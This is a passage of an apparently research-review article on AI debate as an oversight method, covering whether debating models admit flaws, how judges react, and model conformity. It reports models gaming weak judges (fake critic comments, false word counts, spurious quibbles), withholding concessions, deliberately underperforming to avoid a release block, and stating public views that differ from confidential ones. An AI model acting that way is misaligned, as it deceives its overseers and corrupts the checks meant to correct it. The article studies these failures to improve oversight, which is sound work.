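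When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. Belief rose by about five points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The model could still palter, which means picking suggestive facts, leaving out their context and combining them to imply something false. Consultants did something similar when they quoted only the passages that favoured a wrong answer. A debater under the same instruction could truthfully say that the shop's rating program had passed every test, without mentioning that nobody had tested it on an empty list.

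An opponent might supply the missing context, but the participants heard only one side. Costello and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Still, arguing against the theories had a similar effect in both groups, which makes it less likely that the second group was simply harder to persuade.

A model's training can matter as much as its instructions. In a further study, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% and argued against the theory in most of the remaining conversations. An instruction to admit flaws could therefore have a large effect on one model and little on another that already admits them.

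### Training a critic that was told to be honest

A model that follows an instruction at first may stop if training rewards something else. The clearest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who used open debates about mathematics problems for training. A single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to play both the solver and the critic, whose responses were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

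The solver's reward is *r*, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge thinks the answer is wrong, even if the answer is right.

The researchers wrote two prompts for the critic. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the critic's first duty was to the truth and its second was to help the judge. The critic was to explain the one error that changed the answer if the solution was wrong, and to report finding no material flaws if it was right. The prompt described misleading the judge as a direct failure of the role.

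The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no mistake, it was not supposed to suggest that the solution was correct, because it might have missed something. Instead, it was supposed to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. The prompt therefore told the critic to withhold the fact that it had found nothing, though it didn't tell the critic to lie.

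The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same way under both prompts. Sometimes it pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

Honesty faded because of how the critic was rewarded. Suppose the judge would vote for a correct solution all eight times after the critic confirmed it. The critic would then earn nothing, but it would earn 0.125 if a quibble changed just one vote. Kenton and colleagues found that quibbles occasionally earned a fraction of the reward, although they seldom won a majority. In theory, rewarding debaters by their share of votes might encourage openness, but in this experiment it also gave the critic a reason not to admit that the solver was right.

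A drop in the number of correct solutions probably doesn't explain why the critic stopped conceding. The solver's accuracy rose from less than 67% to about 75%, so a truthful critic would have confirmed more solutions later in training. An inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a separate test, the researchers used an answer key to train the critic to make this distinction, and it learned to do so reasonably well.

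This evidence has important limits. The researchers based their account of the critic's behaviour on a partly automated reading of transcripts and did not report how often it conceded. Only one of their four main debate runs used the Incentive-Aligned prompt. When the critic conceded, it was accepting the solver's answer. The solver had flaws of its own to admit, but the researchers did not ask it to admit them. In the runs that gave it a reply, they told it to try its hardest to argue against the criticism.

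Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training also led the critic to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, although the solver's answers improved.

Training could also override dishonest instructions when following them didn't help a model win. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong final answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes gave itself away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end, it was solving the problems properly, probably because that was an easier way to win votes. But when they also told the critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge believed them.

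### Better answers from a less candid critic

Debate still improved training even though the critic stopped conceding. Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with training by the judge alone and with training that used an answer key, which sets a rough upper limit.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
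| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Its advantage of two percentage points is small, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, while accuracy with the judge alone fell after peaking. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the higher peak.

The judge also remained more reliable in debate. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth (1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for guesswork) stayed fairly stable in debate but fell steadily without a critic. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

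In this experiment, debate made the solver's answers correct more often but made the critic less willing to admit when an answer was correct. The critic's quibbles did not cancel out the benefit of its valid criticisms, at least with the standard judge. Bluffs and invented quotations easily swayed a weakened judge. With that judge, letting the solver reply helped, even though the solver also became more aggressive, using bold text and accusations.

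Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to reward the critic whenever it led the judge to the right verdict, whether by supporting the solver or opposing it. The critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too resistant to changing its verdict. Preliminary debates that allowed draws also did no better than training with the judge alone.

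### Rewarding admissions separately

Another remedy is to stop penalizing the model for admitting flaws. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this for models answering users. After the model answers, it is asked to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and aims its answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. The confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty and completeness, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

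In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it admitted that it had not followed the instruction.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, not only those in which it misbehaved. It usually failed to confess because it had misunderstood an instruction or had not noticed its mistake.

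In the experiment most relevant to debate, OpenAI used the same weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to reward both a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, and its answers got worse while their scores rose. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can earn the most reward by cheating on a task and then admitting it, because the admission takes less effort than another lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking them earns more reward on average. In the confession, another lie might also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it tricked the tests. If the judge accepts that account more than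 half the time, honesty earns more. A judge who would never have found the trick may still be able to check it once the model points it out.

Suppose again that, in the threshold model, hiding a flaw gives a debater a 60% chance of winning and admitting it gives 50%. If winning is worth 1, a bonus for admitting the flaw has to exceed 0.1 to make up for the lower chance of winning. If admitting a fatal flaw would cut the chance to 20%, the bonus has to exceed 0.4. If the debater instead admits the flaw in a separate report that can't affect the verdict, it keeps its 60% chance and can also earn the bonus. Even a small bonus could then be enough, provided the debater expects whoever assesses the report to recognise an honest one.

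That condition may fail for subtle flaws. An assessor might, for example, notice a missing flaw only 2% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time. If both outcomes reduce the debater's reward equally, it does better to leave the flaw out. It could fill the report with minor faults that are easy to verify. The reward would have to weight serious flaws much more heavily, and the assessor might need help from the opponent, which could be rewarded for finding important omissions.

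Researchers would also have to change what the report covers. Confessions concern whether a model followed its instructions, and a debater told to defend an answer can follow them perfectly by ignoring an awkward passage in the story. Researchers would need to ask specifically for the strongest evidence against the answer and the weakest step in the argument. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out things they did not think to ask about. In one of their tests, models had deliberately answered badly because a rule would block their release if they scored too well. Some confessed to the wrong answers but not to the reason for them.

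Asking a debater about a particular speech should work better than asking how honest it is in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares how models say they would behave with what they did. When researchers asked models directly how they would behave in a type of situation described in the abstract, the correlation between their answers and their behaviour was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Most of this understatement disappeared when researchers asked about AI assistants in general instead.

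Some evidence suggests that learning to admit mistakes can make models more honest in other ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to reveal hidden aims. Its own method trains a small add-on to the model to report honestly, and the add-on is switched off while the model does its main task. In a debate, this would let developers train the add-on heavily without making the debater worse at arguing.

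The hardest choice is when to let the judge read the report. If the judge reads it during training, an admission can make the debater lose, which gives it a reason to hide its flaws again. If the judge never reads it, the report may help the developers but can't improve the verdict. Developers could show the judge the report only once the system is in use, but the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on continuing to train the debaters on debate results during use. The reports would affect those results, so the debaters could gradually learn that confessing makes them lose. To prevent this, the developers would need to base the training rewards on a second verdict, from a judge who had not seen the reports.

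## Does admitting a flaw make a debater more credible to the judge?

Showing the judge a debater's admissions improves the verdict only if the judge reacts to them sensibly. No published experiment appears to have measured how the judge of an AI debate reacts when a debater admits a flaw, so any answer is an inference from related research. Psychologists have studied similar admissions by advertisers, politicians and lawyers for decades, and computer scientists have tested how language models score answers that express doubt.

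### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the arguments in its favour, and two-sided if it also discusses the arguments against. A two-sided message may only mention an objection, or it may also refute it by arguing that it is false or does not matter. A debater can therefore admit a flaw and still refute the objection. The defender of the shop's rating program does this by saying that the program crashes on an empty list but that empty lists never reach it. If the defender mentions the crash and then just praises the program's speed, they have not refuted the objection.

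In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the experiments on such messages in a meta-analysis. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) gives the average effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect.

| Message, compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions and refutes objections | 42 | +0.08 |
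| Only mentions objections | 65 | −0.05 |

Both effects are small. If half of all listeners accepted the message they heard, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% accepted the message that refuted objections and 46% accepted the one-sided message. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that about 47.5% accepted the message that only mentioned objections and 52.5% accepted the one-sided message.

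*Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008), a review written for lawyers, reports that two-sided messages made speakers seem more credible overall, whether or not they refuted the objections they raised. A bare admission can therefore make a speaker more believable but their case less persuasive. The effect on credibility also varied by subject. In political and social messages, speakers gained credibility only if they refuted the objections. In advertisements, they gained it only if they left the objections unanswered, perhaps because people distrust a rebuttal from someone with something to sell. A judge who knows that a debater must defend an assigned answer might distrust its rebuttals for the same reason.

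These averages are a poor guide to any single debate. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in how to write a persuasive message, including whether to discuss the other side. They concluded that these choices make little difference and that their effects are unreliable even under conditions that should favour them.

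### Telling the jury first

Trial lawyers disagree about whether to reveal a damaging fact before the other side does, a tactic psychologists call "stealing thunder". Some argue that jurors expect lawyers to present the best case they can, so a lawyer who brings up a damaging fact makes it seem important. Others expect jurors to reward honesty.

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested whether it helps a side to reveal damaging facts about itself first, using students as jurors. In one experiment, 257 students read or heard an assault trial in which the defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. They were most inclined to think him guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less so when the defence lawyer revealed them first, and least when nobody mentioned them.

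In the other experiment, 148 students heard a lawsuit over a shipyard worker who had worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer. The family's expert witness used medical records to argue that asbestos had caused the cancer. In an earlier trial, he had testified that this method was not scientifically valid.

| Who brought up the earlier testimony | Jurors who found for the family |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
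| The opposing lawyer | 43% |
| The expert himself | 65% |

The expert did at least as well by admitting the flaw as by staying silent. The seven-point difference amounts to three or four jurors if the groups were of similar size, so it may be due to chance. If an admission does no harm, as in this trial, then under the threshold model a debater should make it whenever the opponent has any chance of finding the flaw.

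Williams and colleagues' statistical analysis suggested that disclosure influenced verdicts by raising the credibility of the person who disclosed. Stanchi is more cautious, because the defendant's credibility in the assault trial rose only marginally. The assault trial was also an uneven comparison, because when the defence revealed the convictions itself, it also argued that they were irrelevant, and the judge's instructions repeated the point. The defence did not make that argument in the other version. The asbestos trial was a fairer comparison, because the expert gave the same explanation whoever raised his earlier testimony.

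An admission may also damage the opponent. Stanchi describes an experiment in which mock jurors watched opening statements in a lawsuit against a car maker over a fatal accident in which the driver had been drinking. When the lawyer for the driver's family raised the drinking first and answered it, jurors rated that lawyer as more honest and persuasive. They also rated the car maker's lawyer as less honest, less clear and more nervous, although that lawyer's statement was identical in both versions. In a zero-sum debate, both changes would help the debater that made the admission. Here too, though, the comparison was with a lawyer who never answered the point.

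### Why jurors forgive an admitted fact

Greater credibility does not fully explain why early disclosure works. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) used a fictional trial of a driver who had been drinking before a fatal collision. In one version, he admitted this before the prosecutor could raise it. In another, he made the same admission but added that he had felt able to drive.

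According to Stanchi's account, the plain admission led to fewer guilty verdicts than disclosure by the prosecutor, but it did not make the driver more credible. The admission with an excuse made him more credible but did not reliably reduce guilty verdicts. Jurors may have found the excuse self-serving, though it is odd that they also found him more believable.

Dolnik and colleagues found that jurors reinterpreted the evidence, considering the drinking less damaging when the driver revealed it himself. This is the opposite of what opponents of early disclosure predict. The jurors may have reasoned that nobody would volunteer a fact that ruined his own case. That inference is sensible if people admit only harmless facts, but it misled jurors here because the driver had drunk the same amount whoever mentioned it. A judge who reasons this way will give an admitted flaw too little weight when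 a debater has been candid about something serious.

The benefit disappeared when the prosecutor told jurors that the driver had disclosed his drinking first to manipulate them. In a later experiment that Stanchi describes, it also depended on how closely jurors could follow the trial. Some heard a quiet, fast recording with complicated language and had to rate the sound quality as they listened. Early disclosure reduced guilty verdicts among these jurors but not among those who could concentrate on the evidence, who were, if anything, more likely to convict. The researchers suggest that the attentive jurors noticed the tactic and resented it, or overcorrected for its influence.

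People who judge AI debates may be more like the distracted jurors, because the subject is unfamiliar, the arguments are dense and time is short. If so, they would probably forgive an admitted flaw, whether or not they should.

Expert readers may expect some concessions. Stanchi also reports a study in which court clerks thought aloud while reading the written arguments in an appeal. The lawyers conceded almost nothing, and the clerks rejected about 70% of the lawyers' supporting cases as irrelevant or inapplicable. But the study covered only one appeal, and the lawyers had made other mistakes, such as misrepresenting the lower court's reasoning.

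### How model judges score doubt

Language models judge many AI debates, and they can react to doubt quite differently from people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Five models then compared each answer with a correct one and marked it right or wrong. The table shows how often they marked GPT-4's correct answers as right.

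| Judge | Plain wording | Confident wording | Doubtful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Doubtful wording barely affected some judges, but GPT-4o marked about a quarter of the correct answers wrong when they expressed doubt. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they expressed doubt (88.6%, up from 82.1%), so it seems to have penalized doubt whether or not the answer was right. In a small test, nine human judges were almost equally accurate on answers with plain wording (87.3%) and doubtful wording (87.0%).

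In another part of the study, the models chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, which is more like judging a debate. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were worded plainly, 93.1% when both expressed doubt, 88.3% when only the right one did, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% with plain wording to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing, when only the right response expressed doubt. When the right response expressed doubt and the wrong one sounded certain, GPT-4o was right 90.3% of the time, so a confident tone helped the wrong response less than plain wording did. A debater who admits doubt is therefore most at risk when its opponent states its case plainly, without expressing either doubt or special confidence.

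The researchers added expressions of doubt to both right and wrong answers, so a perfect judge would have ignored them. In a real debate, a debater's doubt may be good evidence that its answer is wrong, and a judge who ignored it would lose information. A vague "I'm not sure" is also different from admitting a particular flaw and explaining its effect.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) measures something closer to admitting a flaw, and its results are more favourable. Model judges slightly favoured responses that acknowledged limitations. This trait predicted their preferences with 58.5% accuracy, where chance is 50%, compared with 64.6% for adding qualifications and 64.9% for being assertive. These are associations, and responses that acknowledge limitations may also be more detailed, which judges like too. Still, the results show no sign that these judges penalise admissions in general.

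### What the scoring rules reward

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the judge's own inclinations. Prasad and Nguyen told their debaters that the judge would expect an answer to every major argument and that "dropped arguments are considered conceded". This rule discourages debaters from evading arguments by staying silent, but it gives them no reason to be candid.

Suppose a debater loses one point for each objection it ignores, concedes or fails to rebut, and none for each it rebuts convincingly. The critic raises a sound objection, and the debater knows that a bluff would fool the judge 30% of the time. The debater loses one point if it stays silent or admits the flaw, but only 0.7 points on average if it bluffs, so bluffing is its best option.

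The designer could raise the penalty for a failed rebuttal to 1.5 points. Bluffing would then lose the debater 1.05 points on average, so admitting the flaw would be slightly better. But the penalty depends on whether the reply convinces the judge, not on whether it is true. If the objection were mistaken but the correct reply were too technical to convince the judge more than 30% of the time, the debater would do better to concede a flaw that did not exist.

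A rubric that awards points only for successful rebuttals discourages debaters even more from admitting flaws, because an admission always scores zero, while even a very weak rebuttal might earn a point.

### Two experiments with judges of AI debates

Two studies from October 2026 show how much a judge's verdict can depend on factors other than the evidence, but neither tested the effect of admitting a flaw.

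Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had believed guilty. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical tactic: anchoring (placing information early so that it colours what follows), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They gave these tactics to the side with the right answer as often as to the side with the wrong one.

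Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one tactic. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none of them the other way, so a typical use of these tactics may have less influence.

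If people favour jargon or length regardless of who is right, they might favour a candid manner in the same way. A judge who overlooks fallacies may instead give too little weight to a debater's admission of a fatal flaw, not realising that the rest of its argument depends on the point it has given up.

In the other study, Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people in five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The judges' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points after debate but did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

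Debate affected model judges differently. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The rules didn't let debaters abandon their assigned statements, so the human judges probably improved by weighing arguments rather than by watching one side give up. The study can't show how the judges would have treated an admission. But if models differ this much in how they respond to argument, an admission that helps a debater with one judge may hurt it with another.

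Model judges sometimes do well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19. After debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and model judges 69.8%. Model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5%. The human judges were overconfident, but their confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies, which have no opponent. An opponent may therefore help people judge how much weight to give an argument, and they would need to make the same judgment about an admission.

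### Trust that a debater has not earned

An admission can make a debater more credible without making the verdict more accurate. Suppose a judge initially thinks a debater is 50% likely to be right. A certain serious flaw occurs in 20% of arguments for right answers and 60% of arguments for wrong ones, and debaters always admit it. A judge who hears the admission should lower that estimate to 25% (0.2 divided by 0.8). A judge who instead raises it to 60% out of admiration for the debater's honesty would have done better without the admission.

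Now suppose the debater admits a trivial flaw that is equally common whether the answer is right or wrong, such as a misspelt name in the program's comments. The judge should stay at 50%. If the judge moves to 60%, the debater has gained ten points of trust from an uninformative admission, and could then use that trust to persuade the judge of a false claim.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether debating models can mislead a judge in this way, but research on people suggests that they might. Stanchi describes an advertisement for VIT toothpaste that admitted buyers might not like the colour but promised they would love the taste. It worked better than an advertisement that gave only the toothpaste's good points. The tactic does not always work, though. An advertisement for another brand, Shield, admitted that the toothpaste was only average at whitening teeth, and it did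 worse than a one-sided version.

A debater might also protect itself by raising a weak objection and refuting it. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. During a 1986 election for the US Senate in South Dakota, researchers gave voters messages that raised and answered a criticism of a candidate. The voters became more resistant to attack advertisements, even ones about a different issue. This effect faded over several weeks, but a debate usually lasts only minutes. If judges react similarly, a debater that answers a weak criticism early could make them less receptive to a serious one later.

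Adding an explanation to an admission can earn further trust without revealing anything more about the flaw. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments about a man named Brian who had done something wrong. In the main one, 201 students read that he was a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Across the experiments, people found Brian more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert, if he also explained why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. A language model can write such an explanation for any admission, whether or not the explanation is true.

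Admitting a flaw may help a debater most when the judge distrusts it. *Softening the blow* (2013) reports a similar benefit for companies that reveal their own bad news, but only for those that began with a poor reputation, and attributes it to greater trust. A small confession could therefore especially impress a judge who is wary of both debaters from the start, as a careful supervisor of AI systems might be.

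In a debate, the opponent can point out that an admission is trivial and warn the judge that it may be a bid for trust. Such a warning might work, since early disclosure in the mock trial of the driver lost its benefit once the prosecutor had called it a manipulation. But the driver had admitted something serious, so a dishonest opponent might also be able to turn the judge against a debater that had disclosed an important flaw in good faith.

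## Do debating models give way to better arguments or to pressure?

A judge may take a debater's concession as a sign that the debater was wrong. That inference is sound only if debaters concede mainly when they are wrong, and not whenever someone disagrees with them. The most direct evidence comes from cooperative debate, where several models discuss a question without a judge and can change their answers.

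Suppose one model answers B on its own, sees in the second round that four others chose C, and switches to C. It may have noticed a mistake in its reasoning or gone along with the majority. It may also have been so unsure that it would have given a different answer the second time even without seeing the others' answers.

### Changes that nobody argued for

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates these explanations by giving the same model several versions of the second round. The researchers put 4,900 difficult exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and followed up on 1,040 where the copies disagreed, for a total of 5,200 first answers. In one version, each copy reconsidered its answer alone. In another, it saw the other copies' answers, and in a third, it also saw their reasoning.

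The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Some of this was random variation. In a separate test on 198 science questions, two identical requests produced different answers 22.4% of the time. The wording of the request also mattered. When shown an earlier answer, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of answers if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider.

That left 3,277 answers that had not changed on reconsideration. When the copies saw only the others' answers, without any arguments, they switched to another copy's answer in 960 of these cases (29.3%), so no argument can have persuaded them. Switching could still be reasonable, because the answers of four equally able models are evidence about which answer is right. But of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

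In another 487 cases, the copies changed their answers only after they also read the others' reasoning. These switches look most like persuasion by argument, but they were no better. The copies went from right to wrong in 166 cases and from wrong to right in 146.

### What a good concession would look like

A model concedes well only if it gives up wrong answers more often than right ones. If it gives up 80% of both, its concessions don't help show which answers are right, so researchers need to measure both rates. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) does this by recording how often a model drops its answer after a wrong suggestion and how often it updates after a correct one.

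GPT-4o passes this test by a modest margin. Of the answers it had kept after reconsidering, it gave up 37% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones when it saw the other copies' answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because right and wrong answers may have had different amounts of support from the other copies, so the researchers adjusted for support and counted a wrong answer only if at least one other copy had the right one.

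| What the model saw | Right answers replaced by wrong ones | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The others' answers | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Reading the reasoning raised both rates by seven or eight percentage points. It made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer but hardly any better at telling when it should. The group's accuracy therefore improved only slightly. A majority vote was right on 76.2% of all the questions before discussion and 77.35% afterwards, the same as when the copies reconsidered alone, although the discussion used 57% more text.

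Smaller models can be much worse at judging when to concede. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), when the model was right and its challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenger was right, Qwen did so 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. The paper calls this "close to unconditional surrender".

These figures suggest that a concession can be weak evidence that a model was wrong. If every loss of a right answer counts as a concession, Gemma gives up 74.9% of its right answers and 93.2% of its wrong ones. Assuming it is initially right half the time, an observer who sees it concede should raise the probability that it was wrong from 50% to only 55%. On the same assumptions, the probability for Qwen rises to 64%.

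### Following the majority

When models agree under group pressure, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that they are right. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from different companies whether programs were correct. After a first round of independent verdicts, each model saw the other six models' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion. The majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

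When models changed their verdicts in that round, they moved towards the majority 96.3% of the time. In one case, a model that had correctly found a bug withdrew its finding without addressing the bug, explaining that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs and no model disagreed on any of them, so disagreement could no longer be used as a warning of these errors.

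Persuasion explains little of this agreement, and pressure does not explain all of it. Shu repeated the second round under other conditions and compared the results on 280 programs. The models had initially been unanimous 43% of the time. Unanimity rose to 84% when they simply reconsidered, to about 90% when they saw only the others' verdicts, and to about 94% when they saw the reasoning too. The other models mainly influenced the direction of the changes. When Shu replaced their verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of changes followed the random majority.

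These percentages come from the easier programs. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600, mostly because one model's replies were unreadable, and the models had disagreed more about the dropped programs.

A single opponent can also apply pressure by writing more. In another experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, GPT-4o received a wrong answer from one other model, on questions the researchers had chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. It adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78.2% when the answer came with general text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false explanation. The general text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adopted the wrong answer 23.8% of the time when the other model only asserted that the answer was correct, and 11.8% when it added the general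 text. But the false explanation was the most effective message with DeepSeek too, at 37.2%, so a model that responds to arguments may still give way to bad ones.

### When discussion hurts and when it helps

Discussion can leave a group worse off than if its members had worked alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, in groups of ten copies of the same model. The groups worked on hard arithmetic problems and on exam questions in subjects such as physics and logic. The copies gave the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

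That figure probably overstates how often they yielded. It closely tracks the share of copies that agreed at the end, 90.1% in the same test, so it seems to include copies that had held the majority's answer from the start. The rates at which copies abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones are more informative.

| Model and task | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Group accuracy after discussion | Group accuracy after reconsidering alone |
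|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |

Ministral's copies agreed less after discussing arithmetic problems than after reconsidering them alone, so its collapse on arithmetic does not look like conformity. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the extra text disrupted its reasoning. Qwen passed the test of a good concession, because it corrected wrong answers more readily than it lost right ones, but its groups still did worse than when the copies reconsidered alone. If most of a group starts out right, even a low rate of mistaken concessions can lose more right answers than the corrections add.

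*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports better results. It used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, and the solver has to work out who is who. Groups of models, often of different kinds and abilities, discussed one character at a time. After discussion, the share of puzzles that groups solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. A stronger model broke ties in the final vote, but individual models also improved. The study did not test models that reconsidered alone, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

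Models still tended to keep a mistaken view when the majority shared it. A model that shared the majority's correct view of a character kept it more than 97% of the time. When the shared view was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it only 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the mixed groups, did so 3.6% of the time. These rare corrections were the changes most strongly associated with solving a puzzle. The strength of the models also mattered more than the rules of the discussion, which may explain why Wu and colleagues' mixed groups gained more than did ten copies of a small model.

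### Agreeing only in public

A model may also change what it says without changing how it works out the answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody mentions. After the model answered, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. If it gave in, Ni and Zou checked whether its internal activity still contained the first step, "Spain" in this example.

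Four models gave in on between 8% and 90% of questions. When they did, the original first step was still readable in three of them. It appeared more often than an unrelated word among the 100 words the model was closest to expressing. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 points in two other models, and only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. When Ni and Zou hid the model's own earlier answer, the first step was readable in all four. Hiding it also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, so its apparent firmness had depended on seeing its earlier answer.

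Ni and Zou warn that representing "Spain" is different from believing that the answer is Madrid, since a model might work out the country automatically while reading the question. In an exploratory test, however, they strengthened the internal signal for the original first step in models that had given in. At the best setting, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated signal. The same intervention had no effect in two of the other models.

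Evidence from models' own statements supports the same conclusion. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two copies of a model discuss whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, a copy made a public statement and a confidential one, which the researchers promised not to show to the other copy. In some discussions, they added a reason why one copy might benefit from agreeing with its partner, such as a debt to a sponsor, but they never told it to agree.

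Without any such reason, that copy took one side in public and another in confidence in 2.8% of turns. With one, the average across ten models was 39.9%, ranging from 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one discussion of a promotion, the model wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

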